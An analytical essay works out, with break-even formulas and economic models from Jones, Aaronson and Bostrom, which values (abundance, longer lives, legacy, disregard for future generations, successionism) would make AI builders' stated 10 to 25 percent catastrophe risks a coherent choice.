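# Values under which accepting a 10 to 25 percent risk of AI catastrophe is coherent

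## The stated risks and the break-even calculation

Several leaders of companies developing advanced artificial intelligence have said publicly that the technology may end in catastrophe, and the best-known probabilities they have given fall between 10 and 25 percent. Researchers and journalists call such a figure a "p(doom)", meaning the speaker's probability that AI will destroy humanity or do damage on a similar scale. These leaders continue to build AI anyway, which has puzzled outsiders for some years. The puzzle is as much about the theory of choice as about technology. If a builder really believes the number, what would that person have to care about, and how much, to judge building the better option?

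Five values might make accepting this risk coherent. The builder might put great weight on material abundance, on longer lives for people now living, or on a personal place in history. The builder might also care little about future generations, or accept AI as humanity's successor, so that human extinction would not be a total loss.

The puzzle reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed the post and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) summed up the reaction in one question: why race toward a technology that its own builders believe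 could destroy us? The following month, Fortune reported that Anthropic had listed the end of humanity among the risk factors that companies must disclose before selling shares to the public.

### The numbers and what they refer to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, has given a probability of AI catastrophe, or let one stand, on at least four occasions, and the outcome it refers to has shifted slightly each time. At a Fortune technology conference in July 2023, he put the risk of AI going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. The commonly quoted range comes from a podcast interview on 6 October that year, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), in which he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically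 wrong on the scale of human civilization". Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted those words eleven days later. His estimate combined the risks of a model going wrong by itself, people or states misusing one, AI setting off conflict, and society failing to absorb the change. It therefore covered catastrophes that most people could survive as well as extinction.

On 17 September 2025, at the Axios AI+ DC Summit, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. The social-media post that carried the clip, which Windows Central reproduced, worded the question more loosely, as whether AI "ends in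 disaster". The range Amodei gave in 2023 had narrowed to its upper end by 2025. The two 2025 figures add up to 100 percent, so they leave no probability for outcomes in between.

The most recent restatement is in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), released on 10 June, in which Emily Chang, interviewing Amodei, said that he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10 to 25 percent. The wording was hers, but he did not dispute it. He attributed the probability to the technology itself and to the many countries and companies able to build it, and he compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals but still cannot promise never to crash. When Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, Amodei agreed that "25% is too high" and said the goal was to make it much lower.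 By 13 September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he was saying "We need to slow down."

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded the AI company xAI, gave his best-known estimate at the Abundance Summit in March 2024. He said there was some chance that AI "will end humanity", that he probably agreed with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on "about 10% or 20%", and that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". That October, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad", which could cover much more than extinction. Later reports tend to give only the top of the range. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), for example, puts Musk's estimate of the chance that AI could destroy the world at up to 20 percent. The March 2024 remarks are the closest to the position examined here, because they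 combine a probability of extinction with a judgment that the risk is worth taking.

Neither man is an outlier. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two academic AI conferences, cited in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The same page shows how much estimates depend on the outcome in question. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI and a 46 percent chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" means different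 things to different speakers.

"Catastrophe" will therefore mean human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size. Musk's March 2024 wording fits that definition. Amodei's wording is broader, so some of his 25 percent presumably covers disasters from which people would recover.

### Sincere acceptance and coherence

Someone accepts a risk sincerely if they believe the probability they state and choose to build AI with that probability in mind. Their choice is coherent if it follows from a single consistent set of values and beliefs. A coherent choice can still be selfish or cruel, and whether anyone may make it on behalf of other people is a separate question.

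Three explanations of the builders' behaviour have nothing to do with unusual values. First, the builder may not really believe the number. When an interviewer pressed Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for a probability in 2011, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares complain on their page that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers like baseball cards. Second, the builder may think that others would build anyway. The risk then exists either way, and anyone who prefers survival to extinction has a reason to join in if joining lowers the odds of disaster. Amodei's airline argument is of this kind, and Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage through this period "inevitable". Third, the builder may state the number and then avoid thinking about it. Each explanation may well be true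 of somebody, especially the second, but all three can be set aside here. That leaves a builder who believes the figure, thinks that holding back would make a real difference, and still builds. It is doubtful that any living executive matches that description exactly, and Amodei's replies to Chang suggest that he does not.

### Deriving the break-even risk

Let G be the value of a world in which advanced AI succeeds, S the value of the best alternative to building it, and C the value of catastrophe. All three measure how good the outcome is by the builder's own values, not in money, so a world with ten times the income need not be ten times as good. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the builder goes ahead.

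Building yields G with probability 1 − p and C with probability p, so its expected value is

(1 − p)G + pC.

The alternative yields S. Building is the better choice when

(1 − p)G + pC > S.

Collecting the terms in p turns the left side into G − p(G − C). Subtract S from both sides, move the term in p across, and divide by G − C, which is positive as long as success is better than catastrophe. The condition becomes p < (G − S)/(G − C), and the right-hand side is the break-even risk:

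p* = (G − S)/(G − C).

At a risk of p*, building and not building are equally good by that person's values. The person should build if the risk is lower than p* and should not if it is higher. The numerator is how much better success is than not building, and the denominator is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes.

The same result is easier to remember as betting odds. The odds p*/(1 − p*) equal (G − S)/(S − C), the gain from success divided by the loss from catastrophe. A 10 percent risk is odds of one to nine, so the gain has to be at least a ninth of the loss. At 25 percent, the odds are one to three and the gain has to be at least a third of the loss.

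Scales of value, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales of temperature, have an arbitrary zero and unit. If the alternative is better than catastrophe, we can therefore set C at 0 and S at 1 without affecting the result. Building is then justified only if G is greater than 1/(1 − p).

| Risk of catastrophe | G must exceed | Gain needed, relative to what catastrophe destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1/49 |
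| 5% | 1.05 | 1/19 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1/9 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| 50% | 2.00 | equal to it |
| 99% | 100 | 99 times it |

All of this assumes that risky choices should be judged by expected value. Someone who gives the worst case more weight than its probability would need a larger benefit to accept the same risk. Expected value is still the standard rule, and using it makes building AI easier to justify.

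### Why the bar looks low

A threshold of 1.33 looks low. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the extended version of the June interview, Amodei looked forward to a "century of scientific and medical progress". He asked viewers to think of all the reasons people died early in 1900 and all the things they had to do without, and then to imagine another hundred years of improvement. Many people would say that life now is at least a third better than it was in 1900. If AI delivers another improvement that large, G comfortably exceeds 1.33, and even a 25 percent risk starts to look acceptable.

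With catastrophe set at zero, S stands for everything that catastrophe would take away: the remaining years of some eight billion people and, for anyone who cares about them, the lives of their children and all later generations. To break even at a 25 percent risk, success has to add a third of that value. This is difficult because an improvement can be enormous compared with ordinary economic growth and still be small compared with what would be lost.

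S also includes the progress that would happen without advanced AI. Medicine was improving long before AI companies existed, and it would keep improving, more slowly, if they all closed. Much of the progress in the century Amodei hopes for therefore appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. Part of what AI adds is getting that progress sooner, which matters a great deal to people who would otherwise die waiting for it and much less to somebody born in 2150.

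Then there is the question of what the best alternative is. It need not be a world that never builds advanced AI. It could be one that builds it later and more carefully. Suppose that waiting would bring the risk down to q and would cost a fraction d of the value of success, because people die in the meantime or because the benefits start late. With C still at 0, the alternative is worth S = (1 − q)(1 − d)G. Put that into the formula and G cancels:

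p* = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d),

which for small numbers is roughly q + d. If waiting lowers the risk to 5 percent and costs 2 percent of the prize, the break-even risk of building now is 6.9 percent. It stays at 6.9 percent whether success would be worth twice the present world or a thousand times as much. A builder who points to the size of the prize can defend a 25 percent risk against a world that goes without AI for good, and yet be unable to defend 10 percent against a world that waits. Whether a delay is possible, and whether it would make anything safer, are questions of fact on which builders and critics disagree. No set of values can answer them.

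Some disagreements that seem to be about probability are actually about S. On their page, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Under the formula, a 5 percent risk breaks even at a G of only 1.05. Two people could agree on the 5 percent, do the arithmetic correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, because one counts the next ten thousand years as part of what is at stake and the other counts only the next fifty.

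### Where the values enter

A value profile is a set of weights on outcomes, such as longer lives or the welfare of future generations. It determines a person's break-even risk by setting G, S and C.

Valuing abundance raises G, and the economist Charles Jones has built a growth model to work out how much risk that can justify. Valuing longer lives also raises G, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculations of life expectancy with and without advanced AI. A concern for legacy raises G because success gives the builder a place in history in addition to the benefits everyone gets. The same concern can also lower S, since the builder gets no such place in a safe world where somebody else builds the technology thirty years later.

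Low concern for future generations raises the break-even risk mainly by reducing the value lost in a catastrophe. As a crude example, suppose the lives of people now living are worth 1 without AI, and successful AI would double that. Future generations are worth another 99, and AI affects them only if a catastrophe prevents them from existing. Someone who counts them in full sees a gain of 1 against a loss of 100, so the break-even risk is just under 1 percent. If they are ignored, the loss is also 1 and the break-even risk rises to 50 percent. Giving future people a weight of just 2 percent lowers it to 25 percent. These results depend on the crude assumption that later generations gain nothing from success. If AI doubled the value of their lives too, the break-even risk would be 50 percent at every weight, because gain and loss would grow together. Indifference to the future therefore matters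 most for a builder who expects the benefits to go largely to people alive today.

Successionism, the view that replacing humans with suitable AI would be acceptable or good, raises C. If a world of AI successors is worth half as much as the alternative, C is 0.5, and G only has to exceed about 1.17 to justify a 25 percent risk. If the successors' world is worth as much as the alternative, G − S equals G − C, so p* is 1 and the builder should go ahead at any risk short of certainty, provided success would be at least slightly better. However, the higher C applies only to catastrophes that leave a suitable successor. An engineered plague would leave none, and Amodei's range includes disasters that people cause by misusing AI.

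The same algebra applies if "really, really badly", which is a vague phrase, includes outcomes less bad than extinction. If half of a 25 percent risk is extinction, valued at 0, and the other half is a collapse from which people slowly recover, valued at 0.6, the average C is 0.3. The value a good outcome needs to break even then falls from 1.33 to 1.23, a real reduction but hardly a decisive one.

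### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The executives' figures are forecasts, whereas the break-even risk is the highest risk a person would accept, which people publish much less often. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, published his in a February 2023 blog post, "Should GPT Exist?". He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

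Aaronson's 2 percent is a break-even risk where the only gain is knowledge. It implies a G of about 1.02, which means that the answers would be worth one forty-ninth of everything that a catastrophe would destroy. With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction comes to 160 million expected deaths, a startling number to accept for the sake of curiosity. Yet 2 percent is a fifth of the lowest figure in Amodei's range. The comparison is a little unfair to the executives, because Aaronson's bargain leaves out cures and wealth, and adding them would presumably raise his tolerance. His bargain also shows that a strong enough love of knowledge, which is not among the five candidates, could make accepting the risk coherent.

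Someone who builds AI while sincerely believing that the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent, and that holding back would make a difference, has a risk tolerance of at least 0.25 for the benefit they have in mind. Their decision to build doesn't show how much more risk they would accept, because someone who would stop at 26 percent and someone who would continue at 90 percent would both build at 25 percent.

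### A harder test than coherence

Values that fit a single choice are easy to find. For any risk short of certainty, some value of G justifies taking it. A 99 percent risk requires success to be worth more than 100, and a person can value it at 101 without contradiction. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Coherence is therefore a weak defense of a technology company's choice to take the risk. Finding values that fit the choice is also no evidence that the builder holds them, since very different values can justify the same act.

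Examining what else the same values imply is more revealing, because a person has to apply one set of values to every decision. Values under which building AI makes sense may imply other choices that the person would reject.

In the aeroplane analogy from Axios, Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Someone can coherently refuse to fly on those terms while accepting the same odds from AI, because an ordinary flight is worth little more than staying at home, so its G is barely above 1. But the builder's values do require boarding if the destination is good enough. Someone who accepts a 25 percent risk of everyone's death for a world a bit more than a third better should also accept a 25 percent risk of dying for a personal future improved in the same proportion, or explain why the two cases differ.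 The same person should be willing to let a rival, or a laboratory working on viruses, take an equal risk for an equal benefit.

The values also imply a level of risk at which to stop. A builder who values success at 1.35 should go ahead at 25 percent and stop at 26 percent, where the break-even value reaches 1.351. Few people know their values that precisely, but a builder who says that no risk estimate would change the decision either places unlimited value on success or hasn't made a calculation.

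Under these values, reducing the risk is worth more the better success would be. With C at 0, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth one hundredth of G. If success would be twice as good as the alternative, that is 2 percent of the alternative's total value, which on most ways of counting is far more than a few months' delay would lose. A builder who justifies the gamble by how much good AI will bring, but objects to a few months' delay that would lower the risk by a point, is therefore appealing to values that favour the delay.

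## Material abundance as the prize

The simplest reason to accept a risk of catastrophe is that success would make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asks what chance of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and write as γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total value can never exceed a fixed limit.

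### The stopping rule

Jones imagines a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run AI before switching it off for good. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, which he sets at 10 percent a year. This is generous, since American living standards have grown at about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Each year of AI also carries a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors enjoy their new standard of living forever.

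Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death worth zero, and let u′(c) be the value of one more unit of consumption. Running AI for another year costs a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue while the second amount is larger than the first, and stop when they are equal. Rearranged, the rule is to stop when

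v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. Growth therefore makes the gamble less attractive, even if the yearly risk stays the same.

Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. American estimates of the value of a statistical life are around $10 million, so a typical person would pay about $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, and $10 million spread over that time comes to $250,000 a year, roughly six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption.

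If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on γ:

| Curvature | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to add four units to v. When γ is 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and a 57 percent increase adds the same four units.

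The planner chooses to stop at a total risk of 33 percent, which is lower than the break-even risk for the same prize. Under log utility, a 55-fold rise lifts the value of a year of life from 6 to 10, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. With γ at 2, the break-even risk for the planner's smaller prize is just under 6 percent.

If the yearly risk δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, which is below the 6 assumed for v, and the planner never switches AI on at any of the three curvatures. At 1 percent, a planner with log utility would run it for 40 years. The value of v matters almost as much. In a 2025 paper Jones used a newer figure for average consumption, $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. With that value and a yearly risk of 2 percent, a planner with log utility would run AI for five years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. At a yearly risk of 1 percent,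 the same planner would accept a total risk of 42 percent.

The simple model also favors building AI because it assumes that consumption doesn't grow while AI is off. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post named after the paper it extends, Tom Houlden (2024) instead assumes that the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI. For a planner with nearly log utility, the optimal time to run AI then drops from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 percent to 14. With γ at 2, the planner no longer switches AI on. More than half of the risk that looked acceptable in the near-log case was therefore acceptable only because the model assumed stagnation without AI, which nobody expects.

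### A single gamble

The executives' figures are overall probabilities, not yearly ones, so Jones's second model is closer to their situation. In this model, AI either kills everyone at once, with some probability, or permanently raises growth. Without AI, growth continues at 2 percent. The planner discounts the future by a total of 2 percent a year for impatience and ordinary mortality. Jones calculated the break-even risk for 10 percent growth and for a "singularity", meaning immediate infinite consumption. The rows below for γ = 1.11 and γ = 1.5 use his formula and assumptions but are not his calculations.

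| γ | Most a year of life can be worth (today = 6) | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 1.11 | 15 | 25% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption is worth a risk of only 7 percent because the value of a year of life has a ceiling. That value is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's average, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. With ordinary growth and no AI, the average value of a future year, with later years discounted, is 6.5. Infinite consumption adds only the remaining 0.5, and 0.5 divided by 7 is 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year raises the average to 6.83, so a singularity would add little more. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic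 policy institute, Jones said that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity", since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

The log result surprised Jones. "I'm not log utility at all," he told an audience in September 2025, according to the transcript of the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. He said he did not need a third iPhone and would much rather have more years to enjoy California. In that talk he gave the break-even risks as 33, 2 and 0.5 percent for γ of 1, 2 and 3. The figures for γ of 2 and 3 are lower than those in the earlier working paper.

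All of these figures assume that AI delivers 10 percent growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks a large acceleration is distinctly possible, but that "weak links", the tasks machines still cannot do, will probably delay it. He adds that weak links may also bring the dangers forward, because an AI that is superhuman only at software could already help someone hack a financial system or a virology laboratory. If AI raised growth to 4 percent instead of 10, the break-even risk in the second model would be 12.5 percent under log utility and 2.5 percent with γ at 2.

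### How close to log utility?

Someone who accepts a 25 percent risk solely for 10 percent growth needs a γ of about 1.11 or less. For a 10 percent risk, the limit rises to 1.5. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. If that is right, wealth alone can just about justify accepting a 10 percent risk, the bottom of Amodei's range, but not the 25 percent at the top.

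Under strict log utility, the value of consumption has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is infinitely good and a planner should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to get it. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that economists have tended to work with values of γ above 1. A builder who moves slightly away from log utility avoids that conclusion but should still accept a large risk. With γ at 1.11, someone who would take a 25 percent risk for fast growth should take a 54 percent risk for infinite consumption. That person would choose probable extinction over a healthy, safe world growing at 2 percent a year, solely for the chance of unlimited consumption.

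High values of γ also have awkward implications for the past. Jones notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, so a year in 1870 would be worth 7 − 18, or −11, and the average American would have been far better off dead. Any γ of 1.5 or more gives a negative value for 1870. Under log utility, life then was worth about half as much as life now, which is believable. So one cannot sensibly apply γ = 2 to all of economic history.

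Utility might still have a ceiling. It could be nearly logarithmic up to the incomes Americans have today and flatten out above them, as Jones's remark about iPhones suggests. The height of the ceiling is harder to defend. With γ at 2, even limitless wealth makes a year only a sixth better than an average American year today, and that number is based on data from people making small trades between money and safety at ordinary incomes. The ceiling may also move, as the economist Philip Trammell points out. A person with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or recorded music, so a calculation based on today's goods may understate what future wealth could buy. If new goods raised the ceiling from 7 to about 8.7, a 25 percent risk would break even. This seems to be the best argument for accepting such a risk for the sake of abundance without assuming log utility.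 But many of the inventions that come to mind are medical, and their main benefit is longer life. When Jones also assumes that AI halves death rates, his break-even risks rise to between 25 and 30 percent even for γ of 2 or 3, and most of that increase is unrelated to consumption.

### The wealthy chooser

The people who run AI companies spend more than the average American. For someone who spends 100 times the average, or about $4 million a year on Jones's figures, v under log utility is 6 plus the natural logarithm of 100, or about 10.6. With γ at 2, v is 7 × 100 − 1, or 699.

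If AI brings 10 percent growth at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the stopping rule with those values has an average American with log utility running AI until consumption has risen 55-fold. The wealthy person should never switch it on, because their value of 10.6 already exceeds 10, the ratio of growth to risk. With γ at 2, the wealthy person should refuse any yearly risk above about one in 7,000.

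The single gamble gives similar results. At γ = 1.11, where an average American would accept a 25 percent risk, someone with 100 times the consumption would accept 12 percent. At γ = 2, the wealthy person should refuse even infinite consumption if the risk is higher than about one in 1,400. The wealthy person's acceptable risk stays near the top of Amodei's range, at 26 percent, only under strict log utility.

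Rich people are probably not as cautious as γ = 2 implies. At that curvature, somebody spending $4 million a year should be willing to give up about 40 percent of it to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the year, and few seem to live that way. Company founders may also have an unusually low γ, and Jones told SIEPR that if the entrepreneurs designing AI are very tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that the average person would not. Still, at every γ from 1 upwards, a rich person has less to gain from abundance than a poor one and more to lose. An executive therefore has a weak reason to risk dying to become richer, and unless they have very close to log utility, material abundance can make the gamble worthwhile only through its benefits to other people.

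### Abundance for everyone else

The executives talk mostly about other people's gains. Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" predicted enormous wealth from AI and proposed taxing large companies and land to give every American adult a share. In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, he expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. Musk told a US-Saudi investment forum in November 2025 that AI and humanoid robots would eliminate poverty. Altman was less public-spirited in June 2015 when, according to SIEPR, he told a technology conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies".

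Amodei has been the most specific about the world's poor. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes a dream scenario in which developing countries grow at 20 percent a year, bringing sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income within five to ten years. He wrote that he was less confident about AI's effect on inequality and growth than about its ability to invent fundamental technologies. None of these passages weighs the gain against a probability of extinction. Musk came closest in March 2024, when he said that the probable good outcome outweighs the bad one, but he did not give abundance as the reason.

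Gains to the poor strengthen the argument. Jones told SIEPR that the same rise in income matters far more to a poor person than to a rich one, and that poorer countries might therefore tolerate more risk from AI. For a rough calculation, suppose a fifth of humanity lives at the American average and everyone else on a tenth of it. Assume log utility up to the American average and, to isolate the effect of ending poverty, no value in anything above it. A year of life is then worth 6 to the first group and 3.7 to the second, with a worldwide average of about 4.2. Raising everyone to 6 would justify a risk of 31 percent, more than the top of Amodei's range, without assuming unlimited wealth.

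However, that figure compares instant success with a world in which the poor stay poor forever. If poor countries would instead grow at 4 percent a year without AI, they would reach the American average in a little under 60 years. With AI, at Amodei's 20 percent, they would reach it in about 13. Under these assumptions and Jones's discount rate of 2 percent, the break-even risk falls to about 9 percent. If poor countries would grow at only 2 percent without AI, it is about 16 percent. These numbers are crude, and they would change if gains above the American average were also given some value. They suggest that concern for the poor could justify a risk near the bottom of the 10 to 25 percent range if the alternative is never building advanced AI, but that accepting 25 percent requires a further reason.

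They also assume that the poor would receive the money. In his San Francisco talk, Jones said that if AI replaced most jobs, there would be a very large pie to share, but that sharing it was "a political economy question, not an economics question". If only half of the poor benefited, the gain would halve, but everybody would still face the whole risk.

In the calculation, the poor have so much to gain because a year of their present lives counts for 3.7, against 6 for an average American. A planner who uses these values to justify the gamble should also rescue one American before one equally young person in a poor country, since more value is at stake. Many people who care about global poverty would reject that. But the case for a 25 percent risk depends on this gap, because if a year of a poor person's life is already worth nearly as much as a year of a rich person's, wealth cannot improve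 it by a third.

The same values favor giving money away today. Under log utility, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone living on a tenth of the American average as to an average American, and a thousand times as much as to the person spending $4 million a year. Anyone with a fortune who would risk human extinction to make the poor richer should first give away most of that fortune, which carries no such risk. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

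### Paying to lower the risk

A builder motivated by abundance should also be willing to spend a good deal of it on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much income people should give up to make it less dangerous. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

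s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. He takes a 1 percent risk and values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers implies that people should spend about 1.8 percent of income on safety. The calculation ignores future generations.

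Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and a wide range of assumptions about how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Jones guessed in September 2025 that AI companies were together spending perhaps $1 billion on safety.

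The executives' probabilities are much higher than the ones Jones used. With his cautious figure for effectiveness, a 10 percent risk implies spending about 15 percent of income on safety, and a 25 percent risk about 31 percent. Assuming log utility does not avoid this conclusion, because the value of remaining life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, whatever their γ. Spending little would be consistent only if the executives believed that money cannot buy much safety, which is hard to reconcile with running a company that advertises its safety research.

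Delaying AI is another way to reduce the risk. Houlden considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI bringing 30 percent growth once it resumes. The pause made things worse for planners with high γ. They would run AI only briefly, so the pause removed little risk, and they lost half a year of AI's benefits. It helped only planners with low γ, and only if they also discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. In the best case it raised the value of the future by more than 3 percent. Planners who valued abundance most had the most reason to wait, because they intended to run AI for longest and would be exposed to its risk each year.

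## Longer lives for people now alive

Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, so wealth alone could hardly justify a 25 percent risk. This is much less of a problem for extra years of life. A catastrophe would take away the rest of people's lives and a cure for ageing would lengthen them, so a builder can compare the two without putting a dollar value on a year of life. Of the five values, a strong concern for longer lives needs the fewest special assumptions to justify accepting a risk as high as the executives' figures.

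### Halving the death rate

Jones also ran his single-gamble model assuming that successful AI would both speed up growth and cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That cut would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature | Break-even risk, growth only | Growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
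| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, lower mortality accounts for nearly all of the acceptable risk, and even infinite consumption adds little. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the benefit of lower mortality doesn't shrink as people get richer.

The 25 percent also follows from a simpler calculation, which assumes that every year of life has the same value and that AI does not raise growth. Jones's planner discounts future years by 2 percent a year, made up of 1 percent for impatience, after allowing for births, and 1 percent for the chance of having died. At that rate, an endless series of years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at full value. Halving mortality lowers the total discount to 1.5 percent and raises the value to 66.7 years. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 percent,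 whatever the value of γ.

The result depends on the planner's impatience. If the planner discounted the future by 3 percent a year before counting mortality, halving the death rate would justify a risk of only 12.5 percent. With no impatience, it would justify 50 percent. Jones also tried a discount rate slightly below zero, which is possible in his model because births add people. The acceptable risk for halved mortality and infinite consumption then rose to 91 percent, even with γ at 2 or 3. But most of that gain goes to later generations, who would also live longer and, with a constant birth rate, would be more numerous, so the 91 percent figure does not apply to a builder who cares only about people now alive.

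### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves money out and counts expected years of life. He considers only people who already exist, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, immediately with never launching it. It has four premises:

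1. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.
2. With superintelligence, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
3. The launch kills everyone immediately with probability x.
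4. Every year of life counts equally, whenever it comes and however many a person has already had.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. This is the standard break-even formula, with success worth 1,400 years, the alternative worth 40 years and catastrophe worth nothing.

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year estimate conservative. Most deaths among people in their early twenties are from accidents and other external causes, and superintelligence could presumably prevent many of these too. He also leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers.

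The general version allows life to get better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in the two cases. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If the yearly risk of death stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m. The fraction is therefore people's current life expectancy divided by their life expectancy after success. Setting m₀ to 1/40, m₁ to 1/1,400 and quality of life equal in both cases gives the 97 percent.

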